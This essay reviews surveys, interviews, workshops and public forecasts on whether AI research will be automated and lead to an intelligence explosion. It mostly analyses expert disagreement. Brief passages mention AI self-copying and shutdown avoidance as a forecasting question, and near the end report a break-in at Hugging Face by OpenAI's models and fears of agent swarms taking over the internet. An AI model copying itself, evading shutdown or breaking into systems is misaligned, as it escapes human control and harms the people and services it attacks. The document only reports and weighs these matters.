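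Markov random fields are also not part of how language models work. Researchers have used them, for example, to analyse images, where each pixel depends on those around it. Familiarity with them may mainly indicate that someone studied statistics or trained before neural networks took over the field, in which case the correlation reflects when and where people studied.

The mix of professions may also explain a little of the correlation. Safety researchers tended to know less about Markov random fields and mostly rejected the statement, so including them creates some correlation by itself. But there were so few of them that even if their familiarity was one standard deviation below everyone else's, this would account for only about 0.07 of the 0.28.

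The statement combines how far away AGI is with how important it is. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks the world should start preparing now would disagree with it, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2030 and is worried about it. Someone who expects it in 2030 and isn't worried has no good answer.

The statement about existing ML paradigms is a better measure of what people think current methods can do. Safety researchers, who reported the least familiarity with difficult ML techniques, were the most confident in current methods. They leaned towards agreeing that these methods can produce AGI (mean 3.57), while academics (2.40) and people in industry (2.29) leaned against. However, all nine means for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The gap is still larger than chance would usually produce, but most of the safety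 researchers came from one fellowship, which people are likely to join because they already take advanced AI seriously.

As expected, experts who thought existing paradigms could produce AGI were less likely to call it too far away to worry about (r = −0.31), but this correlation leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Two experts can agree about the potential of current methods and still disagree about how long AGI will take or how much it matters. Some participants did hold a purely technical objection to AGI, including one who wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all".

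### Safety knowledge and concern

Familiarity with safety concepts predicted some beliefs about danger. Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). But the same familiarity was barely correlated with the view that technical researchers should be concerned (r = 0.09), and not significantly correlated with the view that AGI is too far away to worry about (r = −0.14).

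Field calls the overall link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field also marks a correlation of −0.10 as statistically significant in the chart of these results, but with 111 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.19 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of people who have never encountered the arguments, but concern can also lead people to read about the subject. Few engineers encounter the term "coherent extrapolated volition" at work, so those who know it have probably sought out writing on AI risk or have friends who did. An engineer who reads one article on AI risk and finds it silly is unlikely to read many more, and a survey would then count them as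 both unfamiliar and unconcerned.

Other surveys also leave it unclear whether knowledge shapes belief or belief leads people to learn more. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The class may have persuaded them, or worried students may have signed up for it. *MAILS – Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023), which presents a questionnaire on AI skills, found that people with a positive attitude to AI also rated their own AI skills higher. The paper suggests that enthusiasm came first, because people who like AI spend more time on it.

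### The reading experiment

Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Each participant rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, served as a comparison because it did not mention AGI or existential risk.

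Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected to the texts' reasoning, and one complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph".

Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest shift. The experiment is therefore good evidence only that a short text does not change experts' views dramatically. None of the texts taught readers how language models work, so even a large effect would not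 have shown how technical knowledge affects their beliefs.

### AI literacy in the general public

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured knowledge more carefully than Field did, though among consumers. They used multiple-choice tests with right and wrong answers. In a comparison of 27 countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They attribute this to a sense that AI is magical, which fades once a person understands how the system works.

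In one study, 1,000 people answered 17 questions about AI. Each additional correct answer was associated with rating AI 0.13 points less magical on a seven-point scale, but 0.07 points more capable at tasks such as composing a song or driving a car. Both links were weak, with test scores explaining about 4% of the variation in how magical people found AI and 2% of the variation in how capable they found it. People who scored higher were also slightly less afraid of AI's effect on humanity.

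In this sample, people who knew more about AI found it less magical but rated it more capable, which counts against the simple idea that AI impresses only people who don't understand it. However, the ratings concerned particular tasks, and people who think AI can fly a plane may have no opinion on whether it can improve itself. Tully and colleagues also measured knowledge without trying to change it, and call for experiments on how AI education affects attitudes.

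The link between knowing less about AI and using it more is narrower than the title of the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study of 401 people's past use of AI. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, health apps and other tools that do not mainly produce text. The link was weaker for language models such as ChatGPT, used as writing assistants, and was statistically significant only with some choices of control variables. The reanalysis did not test whether seeing AI as magical explains the link.

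*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 Swedish survey of 1,026 people that asked about something closer to an intelligence explosion. About 34% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected machines that could do every job as well as humans. Some respondents evidently expected superintelligence without human-level AI, which suggests that many had no settled view of either.

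Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into optimists, sceptics who expected little change, and an ambivalent group who expected both benefits and serious harm. People who rated their own AI knowledge as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. But self-rated knowledge did not significantly predict whether someone was optimistic or ambivalent, although 65% of the ambivalent group and only 11% of the optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In this survey, people who felt well informed were more likely to think AI would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would escape human control.

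### Lessons in how language models work

In a few studies, researchers taught people about AI and then measured what they thought of it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video explained next-word prediction, attention, how a model chooses among probable words, and training on large amounts of text. It covered much of how language models work but left out reinforcement learning.

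Afterwards, participants rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as reasoning, remembering and having intentions. The technical video did not change these ratings, but a video that presented language models as companions raised them. Participants who watched any video were more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7). If the same is true of forecasts, a short technical lesson could make people more confident in their forecasts without changing them.

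Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked people about the future in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave participants seven or eight pages to read and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Some participants read three texts about language models: an explainer, an article on how little researchers understand them, and OpenAI's announcement of a model trained to reason. Others read about online shops' recommendation systems. Each set of readings came in two versions, one describing AI in more human terms.

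Before and after reading, participants said whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. Among those with an opinion, the share who said yes stayed at 39% with one version of the language model packet and fell from 40% to 35% with the other, which could easily be chance. People who read about recommendation systems changed their answers about as little. Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so this is a rough test of whether reading about language models changes expectations, and it showed no sign of a large effect. A single reading can change some attitudes, since a separate packet of warnings about AI made people's view of its effect on society more negative.

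*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports on a series of school workshops. Afterwards, students said they understood much better how developers train AI, but their attitudes to AI hardly changed. They also became more interested in AI careers, so the workshops might still affect their views later, if they go on to work in the field.

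None of these studies measured beliefs about an intelligence explosion. No published study appears to have both tested how well people understand language models and surveyed their views on whether, and how fast, AI would improve itself.

### A direct test

Such a study could start by surveying about 800 people, including engineers at frontier AI companies, academics, economists and programmers who work outside AI. With that many people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1. Participants would take a quiz on language model mechanics, such as whether a conversation changes a model's weights, or how training on checkable answers differs from predicting text. The quiz would need some questions hard enough to separate the specialists, and would have to leave out any that experts still dispute, such as whether language models truly understand what they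 write. Separate quizzes would cover the economics of research and AI safety.

Participants would make separate forecasts about the arrival, feedback and speed of automated AI research. They would first give the probability that AI can do every part of AI research by 2030 and by 2040. Then, assuming that it can and that the set of chips stays fixed, they would say whether each doubling of software quality would take more or less time than the one before, and estimate how long the first ten doublings would take. They would also report their employer, their years in the field and when they first became interested in advanced AI, so that researchers could compare people with similar backgrounds.

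To find out whether knowledge changes forecasts, the researchers could then offer free ten-hour courses to 600 programmers with no background in AI. They would randomly assign 200 to a course on how language models work, 200 to one on the economics of research and 200 to one on an unrelated subject, such as databases. If people's first forecasts predict their later ones well, a study of this size could detect a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Everyone would repeat the quizzes and forecasts at the end of the course and again six months later.

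The choice of material would strongly affect what students came to believe. Teaching only LeCun's formula for compounding errors would encourage pessimism about AI progress, and teaching only how to calculate the number of copies of a model a company could run would encourage optimism. Two specialists with opposite forecasts could check the lessons for bias.

Based on the growth models, the mechanics course should mainly change estimates of generation time, and the economics course estimates of r. The researchers would need to track individual changes as well as the average, since the same lessons might make half the class more sceptical of an intelligence explosion and the other half more inclined to expect one.

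This experiment would not cover people who already know the mechanics, but researchers could randomise something else that those people lack. For instance, economists could brief a random half of a group of engineers on the estimates of r, or a frontier AI company could let a random half of a group of academics work with an unreleased model for a month. Comparing the forecasts of academics who had access with those of academics who did not would begin to separate the effect of working with such a model from the effect of choosing to join the company that built it.

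## Interviews and workshops on why experts disagree

Nobody has yet run such experiments, but several research teams have asked specialists to explain their forecasts. Interviews are a poor way to measure how common an opinion is, but they are better for finding the step in the argument where people disagree.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts or earlier interviewees, whom the team had asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), three worked at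 other companies and two at nonprofits. Almost all of them build or study AI systems for a living.

### Agreement on the route

Seventeen of the 25 described much the same sequence, in which AI gets better at programming, then takes over research tasks under human direction, and eventually runs whole research projects alone. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research.

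Experts disagreed about whether current trends would continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected that they would. Others thought that large obstacles remained and that getting past them would take a conceptual breakthrough.

Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 at some point expressed doubt about explosive growth. Most of the doubters therefore accepted that AI can help improve AI, and questioned whether the improvements would build on each other fast enough to cause explosive growth. If 12 people expected automated research and 16 doubted an explosion, at least three of the 25 must have done both.

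The figure of 16 is loose because a single sceptical passage was enough for someone to be counted. Someone who expected an explosion but worried that a chip shortage might delay it could be grouped with someone who thought it impossible. The wording of the definition may also have mattered. The paper's main text defines an intelligence explosion as exponential growth, but the interview script describes AI that "quickly" develops better AI, with explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expected steady exponential progress could accept the first definition and reject the second.

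### Doing research and choosing what to research

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected good ideas to be harder to automate. Both optimists and sceptics made this distinction. According to Field, they disagreed about whether groundbreaking ideas differ from what models already produce only in degree or also in kind.

One doctoral student thought it would be hard to train AI to come up with good research ideas, for two reasons. Nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field, so there is little to train a model on. Good ideas are also rare, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two other interviewees thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part was throwing out the bad ones.

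The same student nevertheless expected AI to find ways to make pre-training significantly more efficient within a year or two. In the feedback model, an efficiency gain speeds up later research even if it isn't groundbreaking. With enough ordinary gains, AI progress could accelerate sharply even if the student is right about groundbreaking ideas.

On the optimistic side, a professor described AI research as a huge search through possible settings for a model and its training, and saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does. A company researcher thought the important threshold was a model's ability to judge its own answers, because human time would then no longer limit research. This researcher also used METR's time horizons for planning. Five more doublings, at four months each, would bring AI to tasks that take a person 40 hours by about spring 2027.

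Eleven people named computing power as a possible constraint and five named data. Some thought companies could solve the shortage by building more computing power, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. This kind of doubt isn't mechanistic pessimism. The student's worry about models learning the typical case is much closer to it.

### How firm the divide is

Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics' views varied more and academics more often named major obstacles. People who had left the companies held mixed views. There were exceptions, including the professor who saw no obstacle. One company researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working, because it already seemed to be happening gradually.

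A comparison of seven company researchers with nine academics is weak evidence. Even if six of the seven company researchers had seen a clear path and only three of the nine academics had, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. The sample was also not random, since only 14% of those invited took part and the team looked for contrarians.

How the team sorted the answers is also a problem. Field devised the interview categories alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed with them. For the charts that compare employers, the team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, classify each transcript. The example prompt in the paper's appendix includes the person's type of employer. If the team used the same format throughout, Claude could have read an ambiguous answer as sceptical when it came from an academic and as confident when it came from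 someone at a company. The team could easily check this by rerunning the classification without the employer.

Participants' accounts of their workplaces are better evidence, because both sides described the same contrast. Every participant from a frontier AI company reported regularly discussing recursive improvement with colleagues, and some said their leaders encouraged this. A doctoral student said anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

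### Selection, experience, incentives and culture

Interviewees offered several explanations for the contrast. One is selection, meaning that people who already believe in rapid progress go to work at the companies. This could produce a large gap even if nobody learns anything on the job. If 30% of doctoral students expect an explosion, and those students are three times as likely as the others to join a frontier company, 56% of the recruits will already expect one when they start.

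Another is first-hand experience. A former company researcher recalled that insiders had watched one argument after another against further progress turn out to be false. Outsiders could reasonably defer to this kind of knowledge, but it is mainly about how quickly models gain abilities. It is weaker evidence about whether research will keep speeding up once AI does it, which nobody has yet experienced. Outsiders also get to use most models eventually, so early access alone should put insiders ahead by months rather than create a lasting difference of opinion.

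More sceptical interviewees pointed to financial incentives, since companies depend on investors, who reward big promises. This explains public statements better than it explains these interviews, which were anonymous. 20 of the 25 interviewees also called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That would be an unusual way to promote a product, although calling a technology dangerous can also make it sound powerful. Incentives could still influence beliefs more subtly, by making people more comfortable believing claims that support the value of their shares.

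Academic culture may instead push experts toward skepticism. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Academics have good reason to be critical after decades of broken promises about AI, so this habit could make their forecasts better or worse. It might also mean that some academics take an explosion more seriously than they admit.

These explanations make different predictions about people who move between the two worlds.

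| Explanation | Before joining a company | While working there | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already more optimistic than fellow students | Little change | Little change |
| First-hand experience | Much like fellow students | More optimistic, especially with access to unreleased models | Stays optimistic, while outsiders catch up |
| Commercial incentives | Much like fellow students | More optimistic as the financial stake grows | Less optimistic once the stake is gone |
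| Academic culture | More optimistic in private than in public | Soon speaks more freely | More guarded again on returning to a university |

The mixed views of the four former employees fit the prediction about incentives, but sceptics may also be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to distinguish these explanations. A proper test would follow several hundred doctoral students for five years, including those who turn down a job offer from an AI company, and ask them for anonymous forecasts every few months. More than one explanation is probably true. For example, someone who already expects a fast intelligence explosion may join a company, watch its models improve and receive shares in the same year.

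Reports from other countries suggest that culture influences what experts believe. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there do not think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications. European interviewees also described more scepticism at home than in Silicon Valley. Engineers in these places learn how language models work from the same papers. However, these are a few people's impressions, and in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did.

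### Why LEAP found no such divide

Members of the four professions on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave similar forecasts. One likely reason is that few of the panel's industry experts work at frontier AI companies. Another likely reason is that the comparison left out the speed of automated research, about which the interviewed academics were especially doubtful.

The format may also have contributed. LEAP's panellists write down numbers, while the interviewees talked and somebody else sorted their answers into categories. A researcher who gives automated research a 60% chance by 2035 may sound as if they see no obstacles, while one who gives it 45% may talk mostly about them. Sorting them into two camps makes a modest difference look fundamental. The institute could check this by comparing how the professors on its panel and the staff of leading companies answered its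 late-2025 questions about AI research.

### Disagreement inside the companies

In earlier interviews, even people with similar jobs disagreed widely. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers what they expected over the following five years. All eight expected the automation of research to come mainly from automating engineering tasks such as coding and debugging. Two thought that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their own work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

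One pessimist gave an unusually clear argument based on how language models work, saying that research requires finding the simplest truth in messy data and that "next token prediction seems a far cry away from that behavior". Most of the other pessimists talked about practical weaknesses, such as unreliable code and poor planning. Developments in engineering, at least, have since favored the optimists. By August 2026, according to Field, Anthropic was reporting that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though it thought productivity had probably risen by less.

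Owen's interviewees disagreed mainly about when automation would come. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (Forethought, 2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 and told them to assume that automation had already happened. In the scenario, every employee of a company has 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour, while the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate. The interviewees then estimated how long a given amount of ordinary progress would take under these conditions.

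| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time with automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | About 4 months | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
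| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

These five people had similar employers and made the same assumptions about what AI could do, but their estimates of the overall pace differed by a factor of about ten. They also disagreed about how the pace would change over time. The fourth researcher expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, whereas the fifth expected progress to accelerate.

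Most of the five researchers thought that waiting for experiments would be the main bottleneck, but they disagreed about how much time better planning could save. The third thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, while the first expected a gain of 5%. The third also guessed that better allocation of people and chips would speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times, while the fifth guessed 5%. All five were very uncertain. Their estimates varied this widely even though the interviewers had found them through their own professional networks and the team considered the sample most representative of people who already expect fairly fast progress.

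### Four pictures of automated research

The same disagreement came up in July 2025 at a closed workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed how far automation could go. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

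Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works. The organisers describe four.

| Picture | What happens to research tasks | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more, and faster research soon removes each remaining bottleneck | Keeps accelerating, with people less and less involved |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more, but the same inputs yield too little further improvement | Levels off fairly early |
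| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks but cannot do others | Can go only as fast as the remaining tasks allow |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over tasks, but research keeps requiring new kinds of human work | May be very fast, with people still central |

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the other parts take up most of its running time. The first two pictures correspond roughly to values of r above and below the threshold for acceleration. Someone who understands perfectly how a language model works can hold any of the four.

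Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute, because both groups can explain away results that don't fit their view. In 2025, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. If AI takes over more tasks, an optimist would expect the rest to follow faster, but a sceptic could reply that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

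People who interpret evidence the same way can still disagree widely after seeing it. Suppose one researcher gives an intelligence explosion an 80% chance and another gives it 10%, and both see a result that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first should move to 89% and the second to 18%, so the gap barely changes. A result a hundred times as likely would move them to 99.8% and 92%. In the workshop's examples, the two sides also disagree about how likely the evidence is under each theory, which makes convergence even slower.

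This is a reason to expect slow agreement, but some observations would help decide between the two pictures. The expanding pie looks more plausible if staff keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, and Amdahl's law looks more plausible if the same few tasks hold up research year after year. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* gives a first list of over sixty research tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. Repeating the ratings would help test whether Amdahl's law applies, but a fixed list would miss the new tasks that the expanding pie predicts. The hardest problem is timing, because setting the direction of research is probably among the last things AI will learn to do, so clear evidence on it may arrive only shortly before full automation.

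In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. But as the example with the two researchers shows, people can all revise their forecasts in the same direction without disagreeing any less.

### A joint statement by two opposing camps

Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor, both at the CSET workshop, had helped write opposing accounts of the future. Larsen co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which automated AI research rapidly leads to superintelligence. Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan, a fellow computer scientist, and both expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised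 to find none.

Members of both camps then published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk in November 2025. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. They agreed that until strong AGI existed, automating one part of AI research would mostly shift the bottleneck to another, and progress would speed up without becoming dramatic. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three writers from "AI 2027" gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

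They disagree mainly about what happens when AI can do all of AI research. "AI 2027" predicts an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory without learning from use in the world. They don't appeal to any limit in how language models compute. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

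One of the shared predictions was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős. Progress in mathematics was therefore faster than either camp expected. This doesn't resolve their main dispute, because a proof requires no data from the outside world. Independent discoveries in biology or robotics would be a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

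### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long, well-organised discussion would bring experts closer together, as it should if they disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists in the subject, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

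At the start, the median worried participant gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The median sceptic gave it 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the debate, which was that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

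The participants understood each other, since both sides could summarise the opposing case well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views after four months of discussion. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of adversarial collaborations in general, only about 34% of the scholars reported a change in belief, though another 41% or so said the answer was complicated.

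The question was about catastrophe, which someone could think unlikely while expecting a rapid but harmless explosion. The groups' answers to two other questions are more relevant. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

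The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

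It attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Likewise, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts disagree about the future of AI more because of their different ideas of history and technological change than because of their technical knowledge.

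That explanation fits public figures who extrapolate from centuries of progress, but fits the company researchers less well. Whether small experiments can replace large ones is a narrow question about AI research that trials inside a company could answer. A person's view of history may matter most where nobody has run such trials.

Colleagues may also influence what experts believe. For both sides in the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, although some might just follow their friends. Either habit would help preserve differences of opinion between companies and universities if most of the people researchers trust work in the same kind of place. An academic could then go years without hearing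 a respected colleague announce a change of mind.

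## Public forecasts by people who build or study language models

Several prominent researchers have publicly changed their minds. Their dated forecasts are available in podcasts, newsletters and open letters, and ignorance of how language models work can't explain them.

### Sceptics of a near or fast explosion

Yann LeCun, who made the argument about compounding errors, told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He said machines still lacked a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. As for speed, he expected these to come gradually, not in a single event. At the end of 2025 LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI.

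In 2025 François Chollet said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer models could adapt to unfamiliar problems instead of only applying what they had memorised. The shorter timeline doesn't contradict his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, in which he argued that bottlenecks appear however intelligent the machine is.

Andrej Karpathy was on OpenAI's founding team, later ran AI at Tesla, and has taught many people how language models work through his videos and small public programs. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents able to do an employee's job were about a decade away, partly because models didn't retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. He had also found coding agents of little help with nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot from scratch, because its code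 was unlike what they had seen before. He saw AI's help in building AI as a continuation of earlier tools such as compilers and search engines, and expected economic growth to stay at its usual rate of about 2% a year.

Five months later Karpathy handed the nanochat training code to an AI agent, in an experiment he called autoresearch. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained a small model for five minutes and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text it had not seen. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Together these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. He concluded that every frontier laboratory would eventually work this way.

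That is a large shift in his opinion of agents. The improvements the agent found on one model also carried over to a larger one, as someone who trusts small experiments would predict. But the agent only made a small model cheaper to train, and did not improve the far larger commercial model that it runs on. Two days of trials also can't show whether the next 11% saving would take another 700 changes or 7,000, and the returns parameter r depends on that.

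Ege Erdil, who worked on the Epoch estimates of r, has shifted his forecasts further. In the spring of 2025 he thought an intelligence explosion was implausible and AGI was 30 years away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he gave a roughly 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is compatible with the 20% if he spreads most of the remaining probability over later decades. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and the lead author of "AI 2027", gave the explosion more than 50%. Patel had expected them to disagree more. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% after a single result that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise.

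### Forecasts of early automation

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a model well behind the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

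Clark, a former technology journalist, argues more from public test results than from how the models work. In one of his examples, Anthropic's models speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On a harder test, in which AI systems refine small language models, the best scored between 25% and 28%, while versions refined by human experts scored 51%.

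Clark's forecast also depends on his view that AI research mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, which takes more hard work than inspiration. In May he doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas. Nothing had matched AlphaGo's 37th move from ten years earlier, and he counted that as weak evidence against his own forecast. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, announced later that month, makes his doubt harder to sustain. Clark argues that even uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly. So someone could accept his 60% forecast of automation and still expect a modest pace afterwards.

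Clark uses LeCun's formula for compounding errors as a reason to worry about what happens if self-improvement succeeds, while LeCun used it as a reason to think language models would fail. Suppose a method for keeping AI true to its makers' intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI passes its errors on to the next. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

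In October 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a later blog post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sam Altman wrote that within a few years AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress". They said that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside OpenAI's researchers may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. This is milder than the original goal because it still involves human researchers, although the company kept the automated researcher as an aim. Pachocki and Altman forecast automation and feedback but not a particular value of r, since AI research could determine the pace of progress whether r is 0.8 or 2.

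Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. He says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Because this claim is about the present, outsiders with access to the companies' records could check it.

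Amodei says he changed his mind about policy. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now wants companies to slow down. His reasons are the faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

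### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". They also warn of a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier ...", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

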